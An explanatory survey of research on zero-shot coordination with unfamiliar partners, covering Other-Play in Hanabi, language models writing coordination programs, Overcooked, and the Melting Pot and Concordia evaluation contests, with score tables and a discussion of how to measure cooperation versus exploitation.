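Agents usually learn team games by self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with fixed teammates. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how this can fail with unfamiliar partners. Two players each pull a lever and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and receive 1. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so agents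 from two separate training runs match only a ninth of the time and receive 0.11 on average. A player that expects to meet a stranger should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains agents to make such choices. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return of the two players' policies. Other-Play maximises

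E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In practice, each agent sees a randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. An agent that always pulls the third lever then meets a partner that might pull any of the nine, and earns 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 still earns 0.9, since no symmetry can move it.

### Hanabi

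Hanabi is a card game in which the players score as a team. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, so the highest score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends if the team plays three wrong cards.

During self-play, agents can develop meanings for hints that are unrelated to the cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". Hu and colleagues found an agent that used one colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

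Twelve agents were trained with each of four methods. The table compares their average score with their training partners to their average score with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Training method | Training partner | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

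In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, so agents can't rely on "blue" having a special meaning. They can still adopt conventions that treat all colours alike, as one Other-Play agent did when it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The card-prediction task encourages agents to use what hints literally reveal by making them predict which cards they can play or discard.

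Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in its random seed, so success across training runs does not guarantee success with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this weakness in the game Yokai, using Other-Play agents that differ in neural network type and other implementation details.

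*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced another remedy, in which an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy. At the first level, the agents use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. Off-belief agents at every level scored higher with Clone Bot than Other-Play agents did. The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) scores lower with familiar partners in exchange for being able to play with varied partners and in groups of different sizes.

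Language models can also disagree about conventions. In an example from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 play a small version of Hanabi in which one mistake loses the game. GPT 5.2 holds a red 1, which it could play, and a yellow 1, which is useless because that card is already on the table. An earlier hint marked the yellow card as a 1. Gemini hints "1" again, expecting its partner to play the newly marked red card. GPT 5.2 assumes that hints mark only useful cards, a common convention among human players, and plays the yellow card.

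### Agents that write their own policies

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had newer language models write policies as computer programs. Each model had two hours to write a program, test it in games against itself and revise it. The model was told that the program should do well with independently written partners, but it had none to test the program with. The finished program then played without the model.

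The researchers tested the programs in two-player Hanabi with two kinds of human-like partner. One kind had learned from records of human games. The other, Will-Hanabi, follows the H-group conventions, which human players often agree on before a game.

| Method | Same run | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a bonus for varied actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
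| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the H-group conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Testing only across training runs would have made the first method look almost perfect. Fable's programs scored lower with each other but did much better with human-like partners. Giving Fable a written description of the conventions raised its score with Will-Hanabi, which follows them, but slightly lowered its score with the other bots.

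The last method combines the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play and penalising it when its moves differ from those of a program that follows the H-group conventions. It scored highest with both kinds of human-like partner. Chirra and colleagues did not test any of these agents with people.

### Overcooked and training with varied partners

Agents can also be prepared for unfamiliar partners by training them with many different ones. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents for Overcooked coordinated poorly with people, and that agents trained with a model of human play did better. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. This method requires no human data, yet people scored higher with these agents than with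 the other agents tested, and preferred them.

Varied partners did not solve the problem in Overcooked V2, a 2025 version in which some kitchens require the cooks to form a convention while they play. The table averages Chirra and colleagues' results for six kitchens. A negative score means penalties outweighed rewards.

| Method | Same run | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
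| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Fictitious co-play agents had low scores even with partners from the same run. The programs written by language models scored only about 5% lower with unfamiliar partners, and programs written by different models also worked well together.

The models may have an advantage because they learned from similar text and share ideas about the obvious way to play. Memory of the six kitchens is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of them and the programs also worked together in two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed.

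When the researchers instead asked the models for the highest score in self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but lost more with unfamiliar partners. Private conventions therefore come from the objective as well as the learning method.

### Strangers with other aims

In a mixed-motive game, following a stranger's conventions may be a mistake. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a stranger that always cooperates, plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The table shows the agent's total reward.

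| Agent's policy | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates with the first two strangers and loses little to the third. But always defecting has the highest average, because it scores 50 against the stranger that always cooperates. Without that stranger, tit-for-tat would average 19.5 and always defecting would average 12. The ranking therefore depends on which strangers the researchers include.

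### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar co-players, most of them mixed-motive. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set out the protocol:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, on a substrate, which is a Markov game with its own map and rules. They may use any training method.
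2. The testers add a background population, whose members the focal agents have never met. The substrate and the background population together form a scenario.
3. The agents play without further training, and the score is the average return of the focal players only.

In resident mode, focal players are the majority, and the test is whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the others' customs. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic.

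The testers draw the focal players at random, so a fixed division of labour is risky. Suppose two of seven trained agents clean the river in Cleanup and five pick apples. Three independent draws will include no cleaner 36 per cent of the time. To do well, agents have to notice what the others are doing and take on whatever work nobody is doing.

As Du and colleagues point out, changing the co-players creates a new test without changing the game. By 2022, Melting Pot had over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024) doesn't use the scenarios, and tests agents only with the co-players they trained with. It also adds up the players' rewards, so its Melting Pot results describe a team game.

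Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise collective reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained on their own rewards. This fits Downes and colleagues' point that training only on shared rewards gives agents no practice with conflicting interests.

### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with four games, including Cleanup and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. In the final, agents from 23 teams played 51 scenarios with background players that the teams could not inspect. Some of these players had specific habits, such as cleaning the river only while others were cleaning. Eight teams beat the organisers' best baseline.

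The winning agents followed rules that their designers had written separately for each substrate, including a way to tell focal players from outsiders, and had not learned anything. One of the learning entries that beat the baselines treated the problem as a team game, adding up the players' rewards and training with value decomposition. Its agents behaved badly in two substrates when trained without competitors, so its designers added some.

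Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. In one recording, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory. The top two teams also ranked highest because of their results in a few substrates, and did badly in others.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to estimate which social skills each entry had. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with the skills they required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The statistical model calculates an entry's expected score by multiplying seven factors, one for each label. Each factor is the entry's ability at that skill if the scenario requires it, and a base rate if it doesn't. For example, an entry with a base rate of 0.95 would have an expected score of 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario that required none of the skills. If the scenario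 required one skill, and the entry's ability at it was 0.6, the expected score would be 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44.

The best entries stood out for their high base rates, so they did well where these skills were not needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are rough because Tešić and colleagues could use only seven of the 16 labels, and some skills were needed in few scenarios.

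### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest for language-model agents with the same division into residents and visitors. The agents talk and act in ordinary text, and a game master program decides what happens as a result. There were five settings:

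- Friends choose a pub, although they have different favourites and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

All agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams wrote only the code around it, which controlled, for example, what an agent remembered and what it considered before acting. The final test had 14 new scenarios with different places, times and co-players.

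Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

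Some agents lost track of their goals or did not follow the strategy in their code. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the language model. Several contestants also reported much higher scores in the development scenarios, which suggests that they had overfitted their agents to those scenarios. The contest used only one small model from 2024, so it is poor evidence of how well current models would cooperate.

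In the last round, the five best agents and the baseline played one another. The agent previously ranked first came last by Elo rating, a measure based on wins and losses, and fourth by three other methods. The agent previously ranked fourth won. Doing well with the organisers' background players therefore did not reliably predict doing well with other contestants' agents.

### Cooperation or exploitation?

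A win rate in StarCraft or a score in Hanabi can be interpreted in only one way, because all teammates share the result. Researchers still have to state which partners they used and how they scored the games. In their Hanabi games with people, Hu and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life, but Chirra and colleagues gave it zero, so their scores are not directly comparable.

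The average return of a focal population is ambiguous because it can rise through cooperation or through exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the strangers' rewards help to separate the two:

| Agent's policy | Agent's average | Strangers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 36.7 |
| Always defect | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 23 | 24.7 |

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) recommend the background players' return as a secondary measure. They did not make all players' total return the main score, partly because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. After the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial strategies.

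The designers of the Concordia contest tried to avoid the ambiguity by choosing settings where an agent does well only if others gain too. But they also included some uncooperative co-players, and the final scenarios let agents exploit others' mistakes.

Adding the strangers' rewards to the agent's own would create a different problem, because ranking policies by the total alone would put the most exploitable one first. Always cooperating has the highest combined average in the table, at 56.7, compared with 47.7 for tit-for-tat, but it earns nothing against the defector, which earns 50.
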